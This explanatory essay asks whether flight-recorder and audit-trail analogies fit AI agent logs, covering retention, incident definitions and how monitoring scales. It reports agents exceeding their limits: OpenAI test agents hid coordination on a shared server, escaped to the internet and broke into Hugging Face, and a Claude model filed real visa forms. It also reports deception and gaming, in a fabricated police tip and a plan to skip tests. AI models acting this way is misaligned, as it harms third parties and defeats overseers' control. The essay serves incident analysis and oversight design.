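# Where flight-recorder and audit-trail comparisons fail for AI agents

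## Recorders, audit trails and agent logs

A flight recorder is a protected device, separate from the systems it monitors, that stores flight data or cockpit sound for use after an accident. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of who did what in a system, which an organisation keeps so that someone else can check it later. Both terms now appear in discussions of AI agents, which are AI models that take a series of actions through software tools to reach a goal, with little human direction at each step. In one run, an agent may read a company's files, change a database, send email and spend money. If the run ends badly, the obvious place to find out what happened is the log that the agent's software wrote during the run. Some people in industry and research have concluded that such a log can do for agents what a flight recorder does for aircraft.

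How useful that comparison is depends on why flight recorders work. They work partly because of the device itself and partly because of the rules about who removes it after an accident and what they may do with its contents.

### What an aircraft's recorders store

One of the two recorders on an airliner, the flight data recorder, stores measurements. The current US rule, eCFR's *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*, requires 88 parameters on airliners built after 19 August 2002, though some only where the aircraft already has the sensor. (The rule lists 91, but the last three concern the Boeing 737's rudder system.) It requires fewer on older aircraft, 57 for those built after August 2000 and 34 for those built after October 1991.

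The list of recorded parameters begins with time, altitude, airspeed and heading. Later entries record what the pilot did separately from what the aircraft did, such as rudder pedal input and rudder position, so an investigator can tell whether the pilot pressed the wrong pedal or the rudder moved without pedal input. Every parameter has a fixed range, accuracy and recording interval, and the airline must keep the documents needed to convert the stored values into physical units. The recorder runs from the start of the takeoff roll to the end of the landing roll, and the airline must keep the data until the aircraft has flown at least another 25 hours.

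The cockpit voice recorder's area microphone, usually mounted overhead between the two pilots, records other sounds as well as speech. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), investigators use engine noise, stall warnings, landing gear sounds, and other clicks and pops to work out engine speed, system failures and when events happened. They use the conversation to assess the crew's intentions, workload, fatigue and awareness of their situation.

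A cockpit voice recorder overwrites its oldest sound when its memory is full. The first ones, in 1966, held 30 minutes. The US requirement was later two hours, and the 2026 rule raises it to 25 hours for newly built aircraft. The new requirement already applies to airliners built since May 2025, and the deadline is later for smaller aircraft. A 2024 Act of Congress gives airlines until May 2030 to refit their existing airliners.

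An incident at San Francisco in July 2017 prompted the change. An Air Canada A320 was cleared to land on a runway but lined up with the parallel taxiway. It descended to 100 feet and flew over airliners on the taxiway before climbing away. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US body that investigates transport accidents, received notice 46 hours later. By then the recorder had overwritten the audio of the approach, so investigators never heard what the pilots said to each other. The NTSB listed 14 events with overwritten recordings between 2003 and 2018, and by January 2024 it had counted at least 14 more.

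Much of the engineering goes into making the record survive a crash. The voice recorder and the data recorder have separate containers. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires a mounting that makes the impact unlikely to rupture the container and expose the recorder to fire, and a backup power source that takes over automatically when all other power fails. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires the container to be as far aft as practicable, but not where a rear engine could crush it, and to be bright orange or bright yellow with reflective tape. Under the rule as reproduced by LegalFix, no single electrical failure outside the data recorder may disable both recorders.

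*Black box flight recorders*, from Australia's ATSB, explains that a flight recorder is designed to protect its data, not the whole device. The memory module must survive a deceleration of 3,400 g for 6.5 milliseconds, and the US NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)* lists a fire resistance of 1,100 °C for 30 minutes. Accidents still sometimes destroy recorders.

The regulations also require that, after an accident the airline must report to the NTSB immediately, it remove the data recorder and keep the data for at least 60 days, or longer if the authorities ask. In ordinary service, no one has to keep any of the data for more than 60 days. A recorder therefore keeps a very detailed record of a short, recent period, on the assumption that someone will know when to stop it from overwriting that record.

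### What audit trails are for

In an invented example of an audit trail, a doctor logs in to a hospital's prescribing system under her own name and prescribes 5 mg of a blood thinner at 09:14. At 11:02 a pharmacist changes the dose to 2.5 mg and types a reason. At 11:40 a nurse records that she has given it. The system adds a line for each act, with the user, the time, the old value and the new one, without erasing the old value. A compliance officer may read a sample of these lines every month, even if no patient has been harmed, to check that only people with the right to change a dose have changed one. The hospital can also use them to show who did what if a dispute arises years later.

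The trail contains nothing about the blood test that the doctor misread at 09:10. To find that out, someone would have to ask her.

A flight recorder is used to find the causes of accidents and prevent them from happening again, while an audit trail is used to attribute acts to people and check that they followed the rules. Aviation law protects this difference by barring the Federal Aviation Administration from using what it learns from a voice recording to impose civil penalties or act against a pilot's certificate. The safety benefit the agency claims for the 25-hour rule is finding probable causes and preventing future accidents. Hospitals and banks keep audit trails in large part so that named people can face consequences for what they did.

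The same data can serve more than one of these purposes, and pilots know this. When the agency proposed the longer recording, several pilots' unions objected that others might misuse it. Some commenters feared scrutiny of earlier flights that had nothing to do with an accident, and some expected crews to censor themselves. The Independent Pilots Association said that other countries already use the recordings to treat accidents as crimes. The agency answered that its own use of the recordings is restricted, but that it has no say over what an airline does with a recorder once the device is returned. When an employer uses a voice recording to discipline a pilot, the recording becomes something close to an audit trail.

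The two purposes call for different records. Someone looking for a cause wants detailed data on the state of the machine, including things that no one decided, such as hydraulic pressure. An auditor wants a complete record of identities, permissions and approvals, and may want it kept for years.

### The parts of an agent and what its log contains

The AI model inside an agent takes in text (and sometimes images) and produces text. It cannot open a file or issue a refund by itself. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, passes it inputs, carries out its tool calls and usually writes the log. The tools are other programs, such as a browser, a database or a payment service. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) calls the harness scaffolding. It describes scaffolding as software that combines the developer's standing instructions (the system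 prompt) with the user's request and tool results, and makes sure the model's output has the right form for a call to another program. The agent stack consists of the model, its hosting, the harness, the connected tools and the deploying firm's own settings.

Suppose a furniture shop uses an agent to answer complaints, and a customer writes that a £180 chair arrived broken. The run might go as follows.

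| Step | What the model produces | What the harness and the tools do | Log line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing yet | The harness joins the complaint to the system prompt and a list of five tools, and sends everything to the model | 10:02:11 run start, prompt v12, tools 5 |
| 2 | A call to look up order 4471 | The order service returns eleven lines; the harness passes the first eight to the model | 10:02:15 orders.find 4471 ok |
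| 3 | A call to read the refund policy | The document store returns the policy: above £150, a manager must approve | 10:02:19 policy.read refunds ok |
| 4 | A request for approval of £180 | The harness messages the duty manager and waits; she approves | 10:09:40 approval 180 yes, user m.osei |
| 5 | A call to refund £180 | The harness checks the amount against the approval; the payment service pays | 10:09:45 payments.refund 4471 180 ok |
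| 6 | An email to the customer | The mail server sends it; the harness ends the run | 10:09:52 mail.send ok, run end |

The ninth line of the order record showed that the shop had refunded this chair a week earlier. The harness cut the record at eight lines to save space, so the model never received the ninth. The manager saw only the model's request. The customer has now been refunded twice, and nothing in the log shows anything wrong.

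This log is in good order for an auditor's purposes. It shows that the right person approved the right amount under the right policy, and it records the approver's name and the time. But an investigator can learn almost nothing from it about why the shop paid twice. She needs the transcript, which is the stored sequence of one agent's inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and tool results, because it is the only place she can see that the order record was cut off. She also needs to know which version of the harness was running and how it shortened long results.

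Ezell and colleagues describe a real kind of fault similar to this one, in which an agent that writes software fails to correct a bug because its scaffolding does not let it observe all the error messages. They sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors come from development and design, and include training, the system prompt and the scaffolding. Contextual factors come from the particular task, its tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts, and are the causes closest to the harm. In the shop's case, the eight-line limit is a system factor that led to a failure of observation. To test such explanations, they ask developers and deployers to keep activity logs, documentation of the system (with access to the system itself) and information about the tools. Using the log alone as the recorder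 would therefore provide only one of these three items.

A richer log than the shop's is quite possible. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, specify eight fields for every action an agent takes. At step 5 they would hold roughly this:

- intent: the refund that the model proposed, with its amount and order number
- policy evaluation: the rule that the harness applied, its version and its verdict
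- human approval: the manager's identity, the time, and the wording of the request she saw
- execution: the exact call that went to the payment service
- effects: what the payment service returned
- context provenance: digital fingerprints of the sources that the model had drawn on, and whether this was a test or the live system
- code provenance: fingerprints of the agent's software and its tools
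- delegation provenance: which other agent asked for the action (here, none)

With these entries, the investigator would have a fair chance of finding what went wrong. She might see that the fingerprint of the model's input doesn't match the full order record, and the code fingerprint would identify the version of the harness that cut the record.

The format deliberately leaves out the model's written reasoning, its chain of thought, because reasoning varies between providers and versions, raises questions of privacy and intellectual property, and may be something providers forbid customers to log. Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have this reasoning. They point to an evaluation of an OpenAI agent whose reasoning showed a plan to cheat by skipping tests. The two positions seem to suit different inquiries rather than disagree about facts. Investigators don't need the model's reasoning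 to find out whether the manager authorised the refund, but they would badly need it to find out why the model thought a refund was due.

### Who makes the comparison

Justin Boitano, vice president and general manager of enterprise computing at the chipmaker Nvidia, makes the comparison most plainly. He was speaking in August 2026 about SAFE, a scheme for reporting agent incidents that a coalition of more than 120 organisations had proposed. In Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), he says the harness, the software that runs the agent, has "visibility into everything the agent is doing" and "is the flight recorder", so his version involves no new device. He expects the records to serve a recorder's purpose rather than an auditor's, because cybersecurity experts who can get at them after an accident can better judge which controls the whole industry needs.

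Bindschaedler and colleagues propose a new component that intercepts each tool call and records it in the eight-field format. Their paper's title includes both "flight recorder" and "audit trails". They start from three situations. In the first, a coding agent has deleted a company's live database, and people dispute what ran, which safeguard checked it and whether a human approved it. In the second, a malicious instruction hidden in a document has spread through several steps of an agent's work. In the third, two organisations disagree about whether one of them authorised what the other's agent did. Tracing the hidden instruction is a search for a cause, but the other two situations are largely disputes about authority, and they call their design an "evidentiary settlement architecture". Despite the "flight recorder" in the title, the design is mostly a tamper-evident audit trail, in which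 each entry carries a fingerprint of the entry before it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues also report that recording an action takes a median of about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes, so a run of 10,000 actions would need about 5 megabytes. In a simulated attack, a text search of a plain log for one particular safeguard check returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a query on the structured fields returned only the correct one. The low overhead is believable, and a small replay of real coding-agent runs showed the same pattern. The search result is weaker evidence because the researchers planted the failures and wrote the queries themselves, and they compared their system with plain logging, not a mature audit product, as they acknowledge.

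Ezell and colleagues also draw on aviation, but they borrow its method of investigating accidents. They model their approach on the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which the aviation industry uses to trace an accident from an unsafe act back through its preconditions and the supervision around it to the organisation. On this view, a recorder supplies evidence, and investigators must already have a method for analysing it.

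The audit-trail comparison is more established in rules and guidance. Lists of principles for managing agents now include auditability alongside least privilege (giving an agent no more access than its task needs) and human oversight. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act provides for automatic recording of events in high-risk AI systems, but Bindschaedler and colleagues note that it does not prescribe cryptographic protection for the record.

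### How the comparison has to work

All of these proposals rest, at least in part, on an analogy. Flight recorders have helped investigators find causes and prevent accidents, and agent logs are like flight recorders, so agent logs will help people do the same. This argument holds only if the features that make recorders succeed in aviation are also present for agents.

This rules out some easy arguments for and against the comparison. Bright orange paint helps search teams find a flight recorder in wreckage, but an agent's log doesn't need it, so that difference doesn't matter. Both records are in chronological order, but that similarity means little because many other records are too, including diaries. A missing feature doesn't necessarily defeat the proposal either, since something else may do the same job. That substitute would need its own evidence, however, because the success of flight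 recorders doesn't show that it works.

Six features matter most for the comparison, and they come here in roughly the order in which an investigation would meet them.

1. A crash, or some other event that people can hardly overlook, tells them that an investigation is due and which records to secure.
2. The record is small enough for a team of investigators to go through.
3. A separate device writes the record, and the people and systems under investigation do not.
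4. Investigators can repeat the relevant part of what happened under the same conditions and see whether the same thing happens again.
5. The failure belongs to one operator, so it is clear whose records matter and who has to put things right.
6. An investigator with legal powers can obtain the record, demand whatever else the inquiry needs and publish the findings.

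## Failures with no crash to start an investigation

The furniture shop in the earlier example refunded the same chair twice, and nothing in its log looked wrong. The customer has little reason to complain about an extra £180. The manager remembers approving one refund, and the sum is too small to stand out in the shop's accounts. If the shop deletes its agent logs after 30 days, the transcript that would explain the second refund will probably be gone before anyone notices the mistake.

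Airlines usually know when an accident has happened, because witnesses see the wreckage or controllers lose contact. The crash prompts investigators to read the flight recorder, usually before its limited memory is overwritten. Many agent failures cause no visible damage, so the company may delete the log on schedule or keep it for years without opening it. In either case, the quality of the record makes no difference.

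### Failure, discovery and the decision to call it an incident

A failure, its discovery, and the decision to treat it as an incident are separate events, but when there is a crash, all three usually happen within a few hours.

A log's retention period starts when the software writes it, at the time of the failure, but nobody can search the record for a cause until someone discovers that something went wrong. The duties to preserve evidence, warn other people and stop the system usually begin even later, when someone with authority decides that there has been an incident. A company can therefore notice a problem within days and still lose the evidence if the people who noticed it don't consider it an incident.

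The three moments can happen at different times in aviation too. The Air Canada flight that nearly landed on a taxiway at San Francisco hit nothing, and by the time the NTSB heard about it, the voice recorder had overwritten its recording of the approach. That was unusual for an airliner, but several of the agent failures that became public in 2026 followed the same pattern over weeks or months.

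### OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to July 2026

The best documented case began inside OpenAI and ended with a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also offers to customers, and of a research model it never meant to release. The agents worked in closed environments without direct internet access, but they could install software packages from an internal server that they shared with agents on other tasks. OpenAI gives a chronology with times to the minute in a technical report from August 2026.

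The trouble started during training, before that test. On 8 May an agent tried to use the package server to get files it needed for a task but couldn't reach. It failed, but left a file behind. On 12 May another agent that lacked a file left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. From the next day, others found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. They didn't have to break into anything, because OpenAI had given them all the same credentials.

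By 26 May, agents had found a way through the server to the public internet. Around that date, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules. OpenAI's chronology lists no response to what the team saw.

On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the server. The next day a security tool raised an alert about suspicious scanning of the internal network. The responders traced it to a run of the hacking test and found that its agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A test of hacking skill is supposed to produce traffic that looks like hacking, which may be why they tolerated the alert.

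Late on 4 July the agents used the server so heavily that it went down. This outage was the closest thing to a crash, and it started an investigation. On 5 July responders found that someone had administrator-level control of the server, opened a security incident, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Early on 6 July they brought a rebuilt server online. They also reported the flaw to the server software's maker. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

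The rebuilt server started empty. OpenAI told METR, a research organisation it had invited to study the agents' behaviour, that the switch erased every message on the old board (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR, 2026). OpenAI also writes that its responders preserved the old server's storage when they took it offline, and in August OpenAI could still date the first note to the minute, so a copy of the messages may exist. But METR's researchers saw only one transcript from before the switch, and no message-board activity from the ten days leading up to it. OpenAI assured them that they weren't missing any critical step, but they had no independent way to check.

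By 6 July, OpenAI had opened an incident about a compromised server, but nobody had declared one about the agents. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know that the message board existed or understand the significance of the agents' communication. OpenAI's responders had identified the board nine days earlier.

Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, and by that evening they had a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran commands on 41 of its production servers and copied four private code repositories. METR counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. Many of them stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

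Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July another security alert led OpenAI's staff to the hacking test, and they began to shut it down that afternoon, though they had still seen no sign of a connection to Hugging Face. They recognised the connection on 20 July, after the two companies compared evidence, and OpenAI made it public the next day.

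About 55 days passed between the internal team's observation and that recognition. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Hindsight makes these signals look clearer than they were, and a large company sees many alerts that lead nowhere. Still, the sequence counts against the idea that better recording would have solved the problem. By 27 June, OpenAI had a log, an alert and a correct explanation of the alert, but nothing obliged anyone to treat agents talking to each other as a reason to investigate.

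The outage of 4 July also shows how the event that starts an inquiry can narrow it. When the server broke, people asked what was wrong with it and fixed it. But after an air crash, investigators normally look at the crew, the maintenance and the airline's procedures as well as the part that broke.

### How long the log would have had to last

OpenAI had some knowledge of its agents' behaviour from early on. In other cases the company responsible knew nothing for weeks or months. In June 2026 an AI agent accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company running the agent learned of this in August, between 32 and 91 days later depending on the exact dates, and told the Australian government on 10 September.

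Another delay involved Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. During its tests, a model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's live website, and the department processed none of them. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form and looked for the real one when the copy failed to load. Anthropic has described such a case but has not named the agency. According to the White House statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, the company discovered these and other incidents in late September 2026 and disclosed them to the government on 9 October.

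The press accounts disagree about when the model sent most of the forms. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) cites a State Department official for 19 applications in August 2025 and one in May 2026. The Greek HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, citing foreign press reports, also puts one in May 2026 but dates the other 19 to August 2026. The one-year difference determines whether a log kept for six months would still have existed.

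Anthropic disclosed a third case with exact dates. On 18 July, a Claude model under test came across a website for submitting information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model made up a sighting of someone near the scene and submitted it to the police. A spam filter caught the message before any detective read it. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police complained about the delay.

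The table compares these gaps with two retention periods. Thirty days is a common default in commercial logging services, and six months is the minimum the European Union has set for some AI systems.

| Case | Failure | Found or understood | Gap | Log kept for 30 days | Log kept for six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note on OpenAI's server | 12 May 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 69 days | Gone | Still there |
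| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 9 days | Still there | Still there |
| Medicare portal | June 2026 | August 2026 | 32 to 91 days | Gone | Still there |
| False tip to police | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 72 days | Gone | Still there |
| One visa form | May 2026 | Late September 2026 | About 4 to 5 months | Gone | Still there |
| 19 visa forms, if sent in 2026 | August 2026 | Late September 2026 | About 3 to 9 weeks | Uncertain | Still there |
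| 19 visa forms, if sent in 2025 | August 2025 | Late September 2026 | About 13 to 14 months | Gone | Gone |

These retention periods are hypothetical for the companies in the table. Anthropic found its cases by reading old transcripts, so it must have kept them long enough. The table also contains only failures that someone eventually discovered, so it probably understates how long failures can go unnoticed. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days, for example, will seldom discover a failure on the 72nd day.

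The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide or use high-risk AI systems to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, which looks much safer than 30 days. An amendment has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. They wouldn't have applied to the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic anyway, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

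The obvious remedy is to keep logs for longer, as aviation did with the 25-hour voice recorder. Storage is cheaper for software than for a crash-proof box, and the structured records that Bindschaedler and colleagues propose take up very little space. But a full transcript may contain customers' private messages or medical details, and privacy law generally discourages companies from keeping personal data without a definite purpose. The possibility that something has gone wrong is a weak purpose for keeping everything. Lawyers can stop deletion once they expect a dispute. Several US state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve documents, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* mentions, but they did so after the company had announced the incident.

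Even after an obvious failure, the record can be lost unless someone knows that protecting it is their job. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of Alaska Airlines flight 1282, a Boeing 737 MAX 9, shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. The crew landed safely, and everyone involved knew at once that there would be an investigation. But nobody cut the power to the voice recorder in time, so it kept running on the ground and recorded over the whole flight. The NTSB never heard what the pilots said during the emergency.

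### Definitions in place of a crash

A written definition of an incident can help start an investigation when there is no crash to prompt one. An employee who notices something odd can check it against the definition to learn whether to save the logs and whom to tell.

On 16 October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the intelligence agency NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published definitions of "control incident" and "near-miss". According to a law firm's summary in the National Law Review, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set to define the task or keep humans in charge. A near-miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Hoefer points out that the definitions don't require harm to anyone outside the company.

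This would have made a difference at OpenAI. In late May the internal team saw agents on the internet despite a restriction, which fits the definition of a control incident, or at least a near-miss. The October document would have given the team a list of next steps. The agencies advise companies to preserve the model, its environment and its logs, including actions the system rejected, to stop the affected runs, and to pause similar agents.

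The document is voluntary, though, and its definition leaves out many failures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If an agent empties a database because of a malicious instruction hidden in a document, the agencies treat the cause as an attack, and the older cybersecurity rules have to deal with it. The double refund falls outside the definition too, because the agent had permission to refund the chair and broke no limit. "Significant" is also open to argument. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look very much like a control incident, while Anthropic describes the real-world impact of its cases as minimal.

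Legal thresholds for mandatory reporting are higher. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state. Officials said the Hugging Face break-in, which involved hundreds of agents, did not meet the threshold, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but it requires evidence of a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

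OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, but only once a model is on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the model behind most of the intrusion was never on the market.

Thresholds based on harm work tolerably well for aircraft, since serious harm to an aircraft is easy to see. For agents, they bring back the original problem because they exclude cases a company could learn from before anyone gets hurt. GovAI therefore recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends rules on which data developers must preserve.

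One argument against lower thresholds is that regulators who receive thousands of trivial reports may miss the important one. Another concerns candour. Hoefer observes that other companies can learn from a frank report what to avoid, but a plaintiff can also learn from it what the company knew and when. A company that expects lawsuits therefore has a reason to define its incidents narrowly. GovAI's answer is a trial of legal protection for those who report early and openly.

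Another OpenAI episode shows that a company can discover a failure by its own agents, decide it isn't an incident, and not disclose it. In spring 2026 OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. Officials at the company knew but didn't disclose it. According to a Reuters report carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the company said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. In mid-September OpenAI introduced a framework under which employees can flag misbehaviour that falls short of a security breach, and safety teams then decide whether to publish. It released six reports at the same time, the oldest about a case from October 2025.

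Even the best definition applies only to events somebody has noticed. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new unit that oversees AI development, told companies in October to disclose incidents immediately. Anthropic could not have disclosed the false murder tip in July or August, because it didn't know about it.

### Reading the records of uneventful flights

Defenders of the comparison can fairly reply that airlines routinely collect and analyse data from ordinary flights, under a programme called flight operational quality assurance (FOQA). The data usually come from a second recorder that is easier to get at than the crash-protected one.

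The method depends on limits that the airline sets in advance. For landings, it might decide that an aircraft below 1,000 feet should not descend faster than 1,000 feet per minute. Software then checks each flight's recorded data against that limit. If an aircraft descended at 1,300 feet per minute at 600 feet above the ground, the software flags an event, even if the landing was smooth. An analyst checks that the reading is real and not the result of a faulty sensor. If someone needs to ask the crew what happened, a gatekeeper, normally from the pilots' union, can identify and contact them.

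The airline also looks for patterns across thousands of flights. It may find that most of its steep descents happen at one airport, where controllers keep arriving aircraft high for too long, and it can change its procedure there before an accident happens. The programme is voluntary in the United States, so to encourage airlines to take part, the Federal Aviation Administration has promised not to use data from an approved programme in enforcement against the airline or its staff, except over criminal or deliberate acts.

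FOQA shows that the strong version of the argument, that nobody reads a record until something crashes, is wrong. The same method can also be used directly for some agent failures. If the furniture shop had flagged any second refund on the same order, it would have caught the mistake that day. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from similar monitoring, in which software picks out unusual activity without waiting for damage.

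A descent rate of 1,300 feet per minute close to the ground is a bad sign on almost any airliner's approach. Engineers know what the aircraft can withstand, and airlines have learned from decades of accidents which values tend to come before trouble. Few of an agent's actions are so consistently good or bad. Filling in and submitting a government form was the right thing for Anthropic's model to do on the practice site but the wrong thing on the real one, and the act of submitting it would not have revealed the mistake.

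The message board at OpenAI was even harder to detect. The agents had permission to use the package server, and at first they used it with valid credentials. To flag their notes, someone would have had to anticipate that agents would use the server to write to each other. A rule based on the notes from May might also have failed in July, because by then the agents were putting messages in folder names instead of files.

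Companies can partly avoid this problem by setting limits for each task. The three US agencies recommend that operators define what each agent may do and restrict it to a list of permitted network addresses. They also suggest planting decoys that an agent would touch only if it had left its proper area. A list containing only the practice site would have stopped the visa applications, or at least flagged them the same day. It would also have defeated the purpose of some of Anthropic's tests, which gave the model internet access to see how it handled real-world tasks. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring works. Companies can do that in a laboratory, but customers often want an agent because they can't list every site and action it will need.

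A model can also read each agent's reasoning and actions and judge whether something is wrong, without relying on a fixed limit. OpenAI has extended this kind of monitoring to its training and testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and they are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. OpenAI claims this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

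If that's right, such a monitor is a better trigger than anything OpenAI had at the time, and it doesn't need anyone to foresee the exact form of the misconduct. The claim deserves some caution because OpenAI made it about its own system after studying the incident in detail, and behaviour is much easier to recognise when its kind is already known. Another reason for doubt is that the alert worked on 27 June, but the people who received it let the run continue. The new rule that staff should pause when in doubt addresses that failure more directly than the monitor does.

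A company can also have complete logs of its agents but nobody responsible for reviewing them. An airline with a FOQA programme has staff to review its flight data. A letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic whether it had collected network logs from its test environments and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them.

Anthropic's own search is the closest that an AI developer has publicly come to reading through the records of uneventful runs. The search began in July with the company's cybersecurity tests. CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* reports that Anthropic went through more than 141,000 runs and found three in which Claude had got into other organisations' systems. Anthropic announced this only days after OpenAI's disclosure, so another company's incident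 may well have prompted the search. Anthropic then extended the review to other kinds of test. It looked first for incidents of similar severity and found none, then looked for milder misconduct and found the forms that its models should not have submitted. The transcript containing the false murder tip had existed since 18 July, but Anthropic took ten weeks to find it and was reviewing transcripts for most of that time.

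## Too many actions for anyone to read

Air accident investigators rarely have as much trouble with a flight recorder as Anthropic had with its transcripts. A recorder that stored 88 parameters once a second would hold about 7.9 million values after 25 hours. Investigators plot each parameter against time rather than reading the values one by one, then stack the plots and concentrate on the minutes before the accident. A small team can study everything the recorder stored about one flight.

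Nobody can plot an agent's transcript like this, because most of it is text: web pages, documents, error messages and the model's written reasoning. Someone has to read the text to know what it contains. A company with many agents produces more than its staff can read, so it can have a complete record of its agents' actions without knowing what they did.

The volume of actions matters less when an investigator already knows which run she wants. Once someone at the furniture shop notices two refunds on order 4471, the investigator can find both runs in seconds by searching for the order number, and read both transcripts the same day. Volume is a problem when nobody has noticed the failure yet, or when hundreds of agents took part in it.

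### How much agents do

Published figures on agent use tend to cover tools and users, not actions. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) puts the number of agent tools in circulation by early 2026 in the hundreds of thousands. Half of the downloaded agents could work in unconstrained environments, and most of those could act for themselves, for example by browsing the web or controlling a computer. Meta's Muse agents, released in September 2026, soon had more than four million users. If each user set off 250 actions a day, Muse alone would account for a billion actions a day.

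Companies also run large numbers of agents internally. According to METR, the experiments that OpenAI started on 8 July, which led to the break-in at Hugging Face, launched tens of thousands of agents. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September that agents often do too much, too quickly, for people to supervise them in detail. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that he added that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

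### A million false alarms

Automatic monitoring doesn't by itself solve the problem. Suppose a company's agents take one billion actions a day and one in ten million does harm, which makes 100 harmful actions a day. The company has a very good detector, which flags 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones.

The detector flags 99 of the 100 harmful actions. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,999,900, which is about a million. A reviewer who opens an alarm has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a harmful action. If she needs five minutes for each alarm, a day's alarms take about 83,000 hours to review, so the company needs about 10,400 people working eight hours every day.

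In general, the share of alarms that are true is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the proportion of actions that do harm, *s* is the share of those that the detector flags, and *f* is the share of harmless actions that it wrongly flags. When harm is this rare, *f* decides almost everything. Raising *s* from 99% to 100% would find one more harmful action a day and save no work at all. For half the alarms to be true, *f* would have to fall to about one in ten million, which is 10,000 times lower than in the example.

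The example overstates the reviewing work because it treats every false alarm as a separate task. In practice, false alarms come in clusters. A detector may flag the same harmless clean-up script thousands of times a night, and a reviewer who has checked one of those alarms can dismiss the rest together. But people who get used to dismissing alarms in bulk will sometimes dismiss a true one.

Suppose instead that the company can afford about 100 reviewers, who together can read 9,600 items a day. They could read a random sample of either all actions or the alarms. Or the company could sort actions by potential damage and review only the alarms in the top tier. Say this tier covers payments, deletions and access to outside systems, and contains 1% of all actions but 80 of the 100 harmful ones. The company could also use a second detector that examines each alarm more closely, confirming 99%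 of the true ones and only 1% of the false ones.

| What people read | Items a day | Reviewers | Harmful actions found | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every alarm | about 1,000,100 | about 10,400 | 99 a day | The one that the detector doesn't flag |
| A random sample of all actions | 9,600 | 100 | about one every three years | Almost all rare harm |
| A random sample of alarms | 9,600 | 100 | about one a day | Most of what the detector found |
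| Every alarm in the top tier | about 10,100 | about 105 | 79 a day | Harm done by actions that the company ranks as minor |
| Alarms that the second detector confirms | about 10,100 | about 105 | 98 a day | Harm that either detector overlooks |

Random sampling works well for common faults. If 2% of refunds lack the right approval, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 such refunds, enough for a compliance officer to see that something is wrong. Sampling is nearly useless for rare harm, and a clean result can mislead. If reviewers read 9,600 random actions and find nothing, the usual 95% confidence limit still allows for up to about 310,000 harmful actions a day.

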